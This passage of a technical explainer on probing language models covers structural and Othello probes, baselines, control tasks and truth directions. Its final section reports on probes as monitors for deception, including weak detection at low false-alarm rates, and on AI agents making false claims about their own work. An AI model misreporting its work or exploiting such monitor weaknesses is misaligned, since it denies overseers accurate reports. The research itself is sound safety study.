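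The structural probe is a matrix B that maps each word's embedding into a new space, where the squared distance between two words should equal their distance in the tree:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

Training adjusts B to minimise the gap between the two distances over every pair of words in a corpus of hand-parsed newspaper text:

min_B Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d_tree(i, j) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

The outer sum runs over sentences, and dividing by the squared sentence length |s|² stops long sentences from dominating. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than unsquared ones but did not settle why. Pythagoras' theorem offers a possible reason. If every link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, two words that are four links apart have a squared distance of exactly 4.

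Since B can stretch the space as well as rotate it, training searches for a distance measure that fits the trees, without relying on the model's own distances being meaningful. Applying any invertible linear map to the embeddings leaves the result unchanged, as it does the predictions of an unpenalised linear probe.

To parse a new sentence, the analyst computes d_B² for every pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) names Prim's algorithm for this step. The algorithm starts from one word and repeatedly adds the nearest unconnected word. The resulting links have no direction, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe in which |Bh|² predicts a word's depth, its distance from the root of the tree. When two words are linked, the deeper one depends on the other.

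They tested BERT and ELMo, an earlier model that also computes embeddings in context. The table gives the share of links that match the human parse, ignoring direction and punctuation, and how often the depth probe finds the root.

| Embeddings | Correct links | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
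| The same vectors after an untrained random layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The most informative comparison is between the untrained layer and ELMo's first layer, which have the same capacity. The 17-point difference between them comes from training on text, not from the probe, which has the same form and the same training trees in both cases. The trees also occupy few dimensions, since a B that mapped BERT-large's 1,024 coordinates to 64 or 128 did as well as a larger one. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes later work in which a single linear probe recovered tree distances from multilingual BERT in every language tested.

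Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep network trained on the same embeddings would almost certainly parse better. They wanted to test the narrow claim that one linear map makes squared distances match tree distances for all pairs of words at once. With a more powerful probe, they would have tested a vaguer claim.

### How labels decide what looks linear

OthelloGPT, the small Othello transformer from the first section, has eight layers and 512 coordinates per token. It learned only to predict which moves are legal, from training data that do not include the state of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, recovered the board from its hidden states with a small neural network but not with a linear probe, and concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

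In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", so that black pieces are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. They trained linear probes at every layer on up to 3.5 million games and tested them on 1,000 others. Accuracy levelled off after about 100,000 training games.

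| Probe and labels | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

The linear probe may barely distinguish black from white, even though its 75 percent score for black and white beats the 61.8 percent from always guessing the most common state of each square at each move. The board fills from 4 pieces to 64, so on average a little over half the squares are occupied. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 73 percent.

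The linear probe fails because the players alternate turns. If a direction separates "mine" from "yours", black pieces lie at its positive end when black is to move and at its negative end when white is. These positions cancel out over a whole game, so the average embeddings for black and white hardly differ along that direction. A non-linear probe can reverse its weights depending on whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't. A large gap in accuracy between linear and non-linear probes is therefore a reason to try other labels for the same facts before concluding that a concept has no direction.

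Other networks besides this small one also represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy.

### Grammaticality in six language models

A language model assigns every sentence a probability, but grammatical sentences can be improbable and ungrammatical ones quite common. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for a representation of grammaticality separate from probability in six base models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

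They produced their labels with little effort, taking 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and Project Gutenberg books as grammatical examples. To make ungrammatical ones, they inserted one to five random words, deleted one to five, or shuffled a run of five tokens. When they had another language model classify 5,000 sentences of each kind, about 6 percent of its classifications differed from the labels. At each layer, they rescaled every coordinate of the last token's hidden state to unit variance and fitted an L2-penalised logistic regression. They chose the layer and the penalty on a held-out fifth of the synthetic data. The best layers were mostly in the middle of the models.

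The real test used three existing benchmarks. BLiMP has 134,000 sentences in pairs that differ minimally, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA and SyntaxGym contain single sentences with labels. The comparison score is the model's log-probability for the sentence, divided by the sentence's length. Each range in the table covers the 95 percent intervals of all six models.

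| Benchmark and measure | Probe | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.71–0.79 | 0.58–0.62 |
| BLiMP, right choice within a pair | 0.80–0.88 | 0.75–0.80 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.74–0.82 | 0.62–0.70 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.55–0.71 | 0.49–0.56 |

Testing on separate benchmarks matters because the synthetic data contain shortcuts. For example, an inserted word can land after the final full stop, and a probe on the last token could learn to detect that. This would not help on BLiMP, where grammatical and ungrammatical sentences end the same way. The probe's advantage over probability is smallest within pairs, because the two sentences differ in little except grammar, which makes probability a fair guide to which one is grammatical. For OLMo-3, the probe scores 0.80–0.81 within pairs, compared with 0.79–0.80 for probability.

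BLiMP's intervals are narrow because it has so many sentences, but accuracy varies widely between grammatical rules. With the larger Gemma model, the probe picked the right sentence 99 percent of the time for determiner-noun agreement, but only 74 percent of the time for ellipsis. Sentence probability was right 82 percent of the time on ellipsis. Accuracy on a new kind of error could therefore be well outside the intervals.

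Wang and colleagues also tested whether the probe merely measured sentence probability. On pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", both grammatical but one less plausible, the probe did worse than sentence probability. Its scores had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.47 with the log-probabilities. The English-trained probe also worked in other languages, though unevenly. For the larger Gemma model, its AUC on Swedish was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for sentence probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, sentence probability was more accurate than the probe in all four models tested.

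## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

Belinkov asks whether a probe accuracy such as 87.8 percent is high or low, which can't be determined from the number alone. The label may be predictable from the words of the text, or the probe may have memorised it. Any large set of numbers computed from the text might even have given similar accuracy. Researchers have devised checks for these possibilities, but they disagree about what some of the checks measure.

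### Baselines from the text and from untrained models

A classifier that uses only the text is usually a better baseline for a probe's accuracy than chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used probes to sort questions into six levels by the kind of thinking they require. Guessing would be right 16.7 percent of the time. But a classifier with no access to the language model reached 73 percent using TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that are common across the collection.

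*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares several baselines for a probe that distinguishes ten emotions.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Probe on the model's input word vectors | 54.5% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe's accuracy is 54 points above chance but only 9 points above that of a baseline using word counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adopts the strict rule that only the margin over the best text-only baseline is evidence about the model's internals.

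That margin depends heavily on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF alone had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic messages and for "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. Both tend to contain telltale words. For sentiment, TF-IDF scored 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a probe, because the meaning of phrases like "not bad" depends on how the words combine. Analysts can also write test texts whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 requests of this kind. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the kind of capability needed 79 percent of the time, against about 62 percent for the stronger text baselines.

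If a probe is only as accurate as the text baseline, its accuracy can't show whether the model represents the concept. For example, a model may represent toxicity very well even if a list of slurs is enough to detect it.

Another standard baseline keeps the model's architecture but replaces its trained weights with random ones. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovered 60 percent of parse-tree links from an untrained layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe could still predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from a BERT with random weights. The paper compares this result to the experiment behind its title, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number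 of comparisons.

*The Dead Salmons* recommends running the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the model and comparing the trained model's score with theirs. If the trained model scores higher than all of 99 copies, the p-value is 1/100. Analysts can also randomise a single block or use a partly trained model, which tests a narrower claim. The paper also lists random rotations, but these are no use for an L2-penalised probe because they leave its predictions unchanged.

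An "untrained" model may be random throughout, like the BERT in the salmon experiment, or it may keep its trained input vectors and have only the layers above them randomised, as in many studies of ELMo. The second kind of baseline is harder to beat because the trained vectors already contain a good deal of information about each word.

### When the probe memorises

A probe trained on a million labelled words might learn which label goes with each word and use the embedding only to recognise the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can do this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, randomly chosen part-of-speech tag. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, every "dog" in the corpus counts as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to identify each word from its embedding and remember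 the word's tag.

Even a probe that memorized every training word would not score 100 percent, because some test words never appear in training. If 5 percent of the test words are new and the probe guesses a tenth of those correctly, its accuracy can be at most 95.5 percent.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are Hewitt and Liang's results for the first layer of ELMo, with 45 possible tags.

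| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is only a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on real tags. This is poor evidence that ELMo stores tag information non-linearly, since the same network can memorise random tags for most of the vocabulary. The linear probe also memorises, reaching 71 percent accuracy on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang found that fewer hidden units, less training data and a suitable weight penalty all raised selectivity on this task. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not raise it consistently.

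Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly from ELMo's first layer, 96.6 percent from its second and 96.3 percent from an untrained layer. Accuracy was only 0.3 points higher from the second layer than from the untrained one, but the second layer had the highest selectivity of the three, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on grammatical information.

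Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since people memorise much of their language too. They add that the control task is unlike real tagging, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the proposed method, which prompts the language model for the tags, scored 74 percent on random tags and so looked unselective, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Embeddings that make words easy to tell apart will help with any labelling of words. Low selectivity therefore warns that the probe could have memorised its answers but doesn't prove that it did.

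Researchers still use random tags as controls for part-of-speech probes, for instance in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026). Belinkov notes that controls are harder to design for whole sentences. Most sentences occur only once, so memorising a random label for each would not help the probe on the test set. The analyst has to work out what shortcut the probe could use instead and design a control to test for it.

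*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that detected only position would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 AUC on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. A sentiment study could likewise shuffle labels within each topic.

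### How much effort a good score takes

Two probes can both reach 95 percent accuracy even if one needs a hundred training examples and the other a hundred thousand. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a score that also reflects the amount of data needed. The score is the number of bits that someone with the embeddings and labels must send so that someone with only the embeddings can reconstruct the labels.

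If they shared a trained probe, a label to which it gave probability p would cost −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of one half and 0.15 bits at 0.9. Since Bob has no trained probe, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total, called the online code length, is

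L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yₜᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₍ᵢ₊₁₎ | embeddings)

where K is the number of classes, tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probe trained on those tᵢ labels. Each term in the sum covers the labels in the next block.

For example, 800 texts in two classes might be split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The labels in the first block take 100 bits to encode. If the concept is easy to find, the labels in the next three blocks might take 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 bits each, for a total of 100 + 40 + 60 + 80 = 280 bits. If the probe learns more slowly and they take 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 bits each, the total is 410 bits. Both probes do equally well on the final block, but the second needed more examples to reach that level.

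Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags / random tags | Code length in kilobits, real / random |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At the input layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet encoding the random tags took almost twice as many bits. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy at this layer was higher on the real tags in only two, but their code length was shorter in all ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also depended on the random seed, while their ranking by code length did not.

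They also tried a variational code, which includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights in the total code length and removes units that don't reduce that total. At layer 1, training cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

Code length also separates trained from untrained encoders more clearly than accuracy does. In a larger part-of-speech test, accuracy at ELMo's first layer was 97.8 percent with trained weights and 95.7 percent with random ones, while the online code was 53 percent longer for the random weights. The online and variational codes don't always agree. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for the untrained model (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), but the online code was 10 kilobits shorter for the trained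 one. Code length also depends on the probe type and block sizes, so it is only useful for comparing embeddings tested with the same procedure.

### Can an embedding add information?

Pimentel and colleagues made a more fundamental objection. They treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, the amount by which knowing an embedding E reduces uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; E) = H(T) − H(T | E)

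The information that an embedding E contains about a property T is I(T; E) = H(T) − H(T | E), where H(T) is the property's entropy, its uncertainty in bits, and H(T | E) is the uncertainty that remains once the embedding is known. Computing E from a sentence S cannot add information about T, so I(T; E) is at most I(T; S). If no two sentences have exactly the same embedding, which is almost certain when coordinates can take any real value, then the sentence can in principle be recovered from its embedding. I(T; S) is therefore also at most I(T; E), so the two are equal. Under this assumption, BERT's embeddings contain exactly as much information about syntax as the text does, and so do those of an untrained model that gives every sentence a different embedding.

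They also conclude, contrary to common practice, that an analyst who wants to measure information should use the most powerful probe available. A probe's average loss in bits can't be lower than H(T | E), so a better probe always gives a closer estimate of it. For this purpose, the distinction between reading a property and learning the task no longer applies.

Pimentel and colleagues then compared multilingual BERT with fastText vectors, which ignore context. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. A neural probe reduced this to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Finnish it did worse, leaving 0.25 bits compared with 0.19 for fastText. In theory that is impossible, because a word in context includes all the information in the word alone. The negative gain comes from training an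 imperfect probe on limited data, so the experiment measured how easy the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues urge researchers to define that ease more rigorously.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that mutual information was never the right target. A list that gave every sentence its own serial number would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's embeddings do. They use V-information instead, which counts only what a chosen family of functions V can extract:

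I_V(E → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | E)

V-information is H_V(T) − H_V(T | E), where H_V(T | E) is the lowest average loss that any function in V can achieve when predicting T from E, and H_V(T) is the lowest achievable without E. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, an embedding can have more V-information than the raw text, because the model has computed features that a linear classifier can't compute from the text. On this view, using a linear probe means testing the hypothesis that the model stores a property in a form that a linear classifier can read. Pimentel and colleagues' proof still rules out the common claim that a successful probe shows that the model added linguistic information to the text.

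Hewitt and colleagues also improved the usual comparison with a baseline. In that comparison, an embedding that reveals a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous would score lower than plain word vectors, even though it contains the information they lack. Their method, conditional probing, trains one probe on the baseline vector joined to the embedding and another on the baseline vector joined to zeros. The difference between the two probes' scores measures what the embedding adds to the baseline.

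For ELMo, ordinary subtraction of the baseline gives 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. Layer 1 is still slightly better, as it is when measured by code length. The higher selectivity of layer 2 therefore seems to reflect how hard it is to identify words there, rather than a better representation of grammar.

### Reading factors from random features

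Even with a strict baseline, a linear probe can leave the geometry of the embeddings uncertain. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) distinguishes two situations in which the probe would succeed. In one, the probed factors account for most of the variation in the embeddings. In the other, the embedding is a large collection of non-linear functions of the input, and the factors happen to be recoverable as weighted sums of those functions.

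The second situation can arise without any training. Suppose each coordinate is a random function ψ of the input x, and suppose a factor z(x) equals the average of β·ψ(x) over all the functions that might have been drawn, for some set of weights β. An embedding has only d of these functions. Averaging β·ψ(x) over them gives an estimate of z(x), much as a poll of d people estimates a national average, and this estimate is a weighted sum of coordinates, which is exactly what a linear probe computes. Its expected squared error is at most

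K²C² / d

where K is the largest value a function can take and C² is a bound on the average squared weight. With enough coordinates the error becomes as small as desired. For a complicated factor C may be huge, so the theorem doesn't say how well a random model with 768 coordinates will do in practice.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests that a linear probe's success does not guarantee. The first runs the regression backwards. A probe predicts factors from embeddings, and its forward fit is the share of the factors' variance that it explains. The reverse fit is the share of the embeddings' total variance that a linear regression on the factors explains. Take an embedding with k coordinates that each hold one factor, with variance 1, and M unrelated coordinates with variance s². The forward fit is perfect, but the reverse fit is

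k / (k + s²M)

which is only 0.02 for 2 factors and 98 other coordinates of equal variance. A linear function of r independent factors can't fill more than r directions, so the reverse fit has a ceiling, the share of variance in the first r principal components. They recommend reporting the fit as a fraction of this ceiling as well.

Spectral concentration tests whether the factors lie along the leading directions, regardless of how much variance those directions have. The analyst takes the first r principal components, rescales each to unit variance, and computes the average share of their variance that a linear function of the factors explains. The third test is transfer, in which the analyst fits the probe under one condition and tests it under another.

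Kutluozen and colleagues used a simulation with two known factors to show what the reverse fit adds. They passed the factors through 256 fixed random cosine waves and then through a neural network with 1,024 outputs. They trained some networks so that a linear readout would recover the factors, and left others with random weights.

| Network | Forward fit | Reverse fit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
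| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Random | about 1 | about 0.2 |

Weight decay shrinks the weights during training. Reading a factor from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights, so weight decay pushes the factors into high-variance directions. The other two tests were less decisive at this width. Spectral concentration reached 0.71 even for random networks, and probes fitted to the middle of the factors' range worked nearly as well at its edges.

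### What happened with vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested pretrained image models. They drew 20,000 cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, half in an underwater style and half in a western one, and probed the models for the 12 numbers that give the figures' positions. The table compares two transformers, DINOv3 and CLIP, with randomly initialised copies of each. DINOv3 was trained on images alone, and CLIP was trained to match images with text.

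| Measure | DINOv3, trained / random | CLIP, trained / random |
|---|---|---|
| Forward fit | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.45 |
| Reverse fit | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.174 / 0.020 |
| Reverse fit as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.02 |
| Correlation after a change of style | 0.46 / 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Training made a much larger difference to the reverse fit than to the forward fit, but even the trained models got less than a third of the way to the ceiling. The two fits can also move in opposite directions. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, the forward fit rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse fit fell from 0.257 to 0.169. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, trained models reached 28 to 36 percent of the ceiling and random ones reached 7 to 11 percent.

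On simpler images, the random model sometimes had a higher reverse fit than the trained one. With drawings of a single shape, random DINOv3 had a reverse fit of 0.61 and the trained version 0.09, although the trained version was much better at forward prediction. When an image contains little except the factors, the embeddings of a random network that stays close to the pixels vary mostly with those factors. A high reverse fit therefore does not prove that a model has learned anything. For two of the six combinations of transformer and simple dataset, which model had the higher reverse fit depended on how the researchers encoded factors such as angle and colour.

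The choice of L2 penalty matters in any study with an untrained baseline. When the researchers used the same penalty for both DINOv3 models, the untrained model's forward fit was 0.33. Choosing the penalty separately for each model doubled it to 0.66. The untrained model's features had far less variance, so the shared penalty constrained their probe much more.

The theorem about random features and the definitions of the tests apply to text as well as images, but none of these numbers carry over to language models. The tests need a full list of factors, which is easy to get for a cartoon or an Othello board and almost impossible for ordinary prose. Sentiment is one of countless ways in which texts differ, so its reverse fit would be low even if a model represented it perfectly along one direction. A concept can also score low because it follows a curve, as "Concepts that do not lie along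 one direction" discusses.

The claim under test, that a concept dominates the space, is also stronger than the one most analysts make, which is usually that the concept has a direction. Stretching the space along that direction raises the reverse fit without changing what an unpenalised probe can read, so the reverse fit, like cosine similarity, depends on the choice of axes. Transfer is the easiest of the tests to use on text, and "Testing a concept direction on new data and by intervention" covers probes that fail on a new corpus.

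### What to report beside accuracy

Belinkov doesn't expect every study to run every control. The choice depends on the claim, but a reader should be able to find most of the following:

- The score of the best classifier that uses only the text, and of the same probe on the model's input word vectors.
- The probe's scores on several untrained copies of the model, with the penalty tuned separately and a note of which weights were random.
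- Accuracy on a control task that matches the likeliest shortcut, such as word identity, topic or position.
- A learning curve or code length, if the claim is that one embedding makes a property easier to extract than another.
- Accuracy on texts from a different source.
- The reverse fit and its ceiling, if the claim is that a known set of factors dominates the embedding space.

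## Testing a concept direction on new data and by intervention

A probe that beats its baselines may still depend on the particular texts it was trained on. It may also detect something the model never uses. Analysts test the probe on a different kind of data to check whether it depends on the training texts. They change the hidden states and measure the effect on the model's output to check whether the model uses what the probe detects.

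A probe can fail on new data even though its direction still tracks the concept. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one visual style of their cartoon scenes and tested them on the other. With embeddings averaged over image patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. But the share of variance explained (R²) across styles fell as low as −58.8, far worse than always guessing the average, because the two styles produced embeddings of different scale. Rescaling the predictions on half of the new data raised R² to 0.16 for transfer one way and 0.31 the other way. Correlation and AUC test the direction because they ignore scale and threshold, while accuracy at a fixed threshold also depends on those parts of the probe.

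### Language proficiency across nine corpora

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) examined whether embedding models represent how well someone writes in a foreign language. They used 6,049 learner texts from nine corpora in seven languages, with proficiency labels from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). They ran the texts through seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters and fitted five kinds of probe at every fifth layer: linear, ordinal and logistic regression, and two small neural networks. Their baseline was boosted trees that used only text length, average sentence length and average word length.

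The score is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each error by the square of its distance from the right level. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. One test used a held-out fifth of all the texts, and the other used a whole corpus left out of training. Scores for single probes come from the best-performing layer, which inflates them slightly.

| Predictor | Held-out texts | Held-out corpus |
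|---|---|---|
| Three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Average over all probes and layers | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Neural classifier on Qwen3-8B | 0.740 | 0.473 |
| Linear regression on Qwen3-8B | 0.677 | 0.377 |
| Linear regression on E5-Large (0.6B) | 0.640 | 0.520 |

The probes' average lead over the surface features shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. More flexible probes and larger models did not solve the problem, and a linear probe on one of the smaller models had the best score on an unseen corpus.

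Only 2 of the 806 Italian texts are above level B1, and only 1 of the 488 texts in one English corpus is below B1. A probe can therefore predict the level fairly well from the language or the essay topic, but this stops working on a corpus that was not in its training data.

The labels aren't fully comparable either. In some corpora they are averages of three raters' judgements, in one they are converted from pairwise comparisons, and in another they are the level of the course the student was attending. The surface baseline, which uses no embeddings, also lost a quarter of its score on unseen corpora, so part of the drop must come from the corpora. The study is strong evidence against grading students with such a probe, but weaker evidence that the models don't represent proficiency, because with these shortcuts available, training was unlikely to find a general direction even if one exists.

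### The dispute over truth directions

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a language model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann replied in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that such probes fail in basic ways. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probes misclassified even negations of statements from their training data. *The Geometry of Truth* reports similar failures for an unsupervised method that looks for a direction separating statements with opposite truth values. A probe that has learned truth should classify negated statements correctly, so these failures suggest that the probes had learned something that merely correlates with truth.

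One candidate is how probable the text is. "Paris is in France" is both true and probable. But after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2 70B still gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. *The Geometry of Truth* measured the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability in that model:

| Statements | Plain | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
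| City is in country | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish word means English word | 0.95 | −0.89 |

A probe trained on plain statements could therefore do well on them by detecting how probable a statement is, or whether it contains closely associated terms, such as Paris and France, but do worse than chance on the negations.

A little algebra shows what this does to the geometry. Suppose the model represents truth along a vector t and close association along a vector a, at right angles to t. On plain statements the two go together, so the difference in means between true and false is t + a. On negated statements association runs the other way, and the difference is t − a. The dot product of these two differences is

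(t + a) · (t − a) = |t|² − |a|²

If association is the stronger signal, the differences point in roughly opposite directions. If the signals are equally strong, the differences are at right angles, and if truth is stronger, they point in roughly the same direction. *The Geometry of Truth* reports all three cases in Llama-2 13B. The differences for city statements and for their negations pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were at right angles around layer 12, and pointed in the same direction in later layers. The directions also varied with model size. For statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the differences pointed in opposite directions in the 13B model but in the same direction in the 70B model.

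Training on plain and negated statements together cancels the association, because the sum of the two differences is 2t. *The Geometry of Truth* trained probes on such mixtures, and included a set of non-factual texts with likely and unlikely endings to check that the probes weren't just measuring probability. It concludes that large enough models represent truth linearly.

That is a good answer to the objection about "not", for simple and uncontroversial statements. It doesn't rule out every other property that correlates with truth. For example, whether most people believe a statement still correlates with whether it is true when a "not" is inserted.

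Truth can also be confounded with the answer the model is about to give. The two coincide when the model answers honestly, so honest examples alone can't show which of them a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this aliasing. Probes fitted only on contexts where the model complied scored an AUC near zero when the model answered falsely, while probes fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. An AUC near zero means that the ranking was almost perfectly reversed, so the information was still there. Testing on held-out examples of the same kind didn't reveal the problem. In one comparison, two probes were both perfect on held-out honest examples, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same deceptive trials.

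### Probes as monitors for deception and misuse

Developers are interested in using probes as monitors because a model already computes its hidden states when it runs, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. To train a deception probe, researchers usually present each of a set of true facts twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to predict which instruction was given from the hidden states over the fact, whose wording is the same in both cases.

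Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard version of this probe on ten deception datasets, using Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUC was 0.689. On one dataset, in which models are pressured to contradict facts they have learned, its AUC was 0.374, worse than chance. It also flagged a lot of harmless fiction as deceptive. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the hidden states contained the distinction between honest and deceptive text, or at least something correlated with it in each dataset.

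The wording of the two instructions explained 71 percent of the variation among 2,000 probes, while the layer and the choice of facts explained 3 percent each. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best wording for each dataset after seeing the results, the average AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.721 for a single wording chosen in advance.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared five probes for each of three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the AUC of the best probe in each case.

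| Behaviour | Held-out data of the same kind | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 (scenarios), 0.706 (role-play) |
| Recognising high stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
| Agreeing with a user's false claim | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) |

The scenarios resemble the training data in that the honest and deceptive versions have the same answer and differ only in the instructions. In the role-play data, the answers differ and the score is lower. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that larger models would do better, because earlier work reached 0.964 on the role-play data with a 70B model. But they cite a high-stakes probe whose score rose only from 0.887 to 0.916 between an 8B and a 70B model, so model size may not explain much of the gap.

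AUC can also hide a poor detection rate, because a monitor that watches millions of conversations has to operate at a very low false-alarm rate. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested a probe for false claims in the reports that AI agents write about their own work. They replayed transcripts from Gemini models through a smaller open model and probed the smaller model's hidden states. The AUC was 0.979. These are the detection rates for the 37 runs that contained false claims:

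| False alarms per honest turn | Runs detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The false-alarm rate is per turn, and the runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 2 percent rate would produce at least one false alarm in 28 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of honest 16-turn runs. The detection rates are also rough because they come from only 37 positive runs. The probe was applied to a different model from the agent that wrote the transcript, so it could detect only what that model could infer from the transcript, not information available only to the agent.

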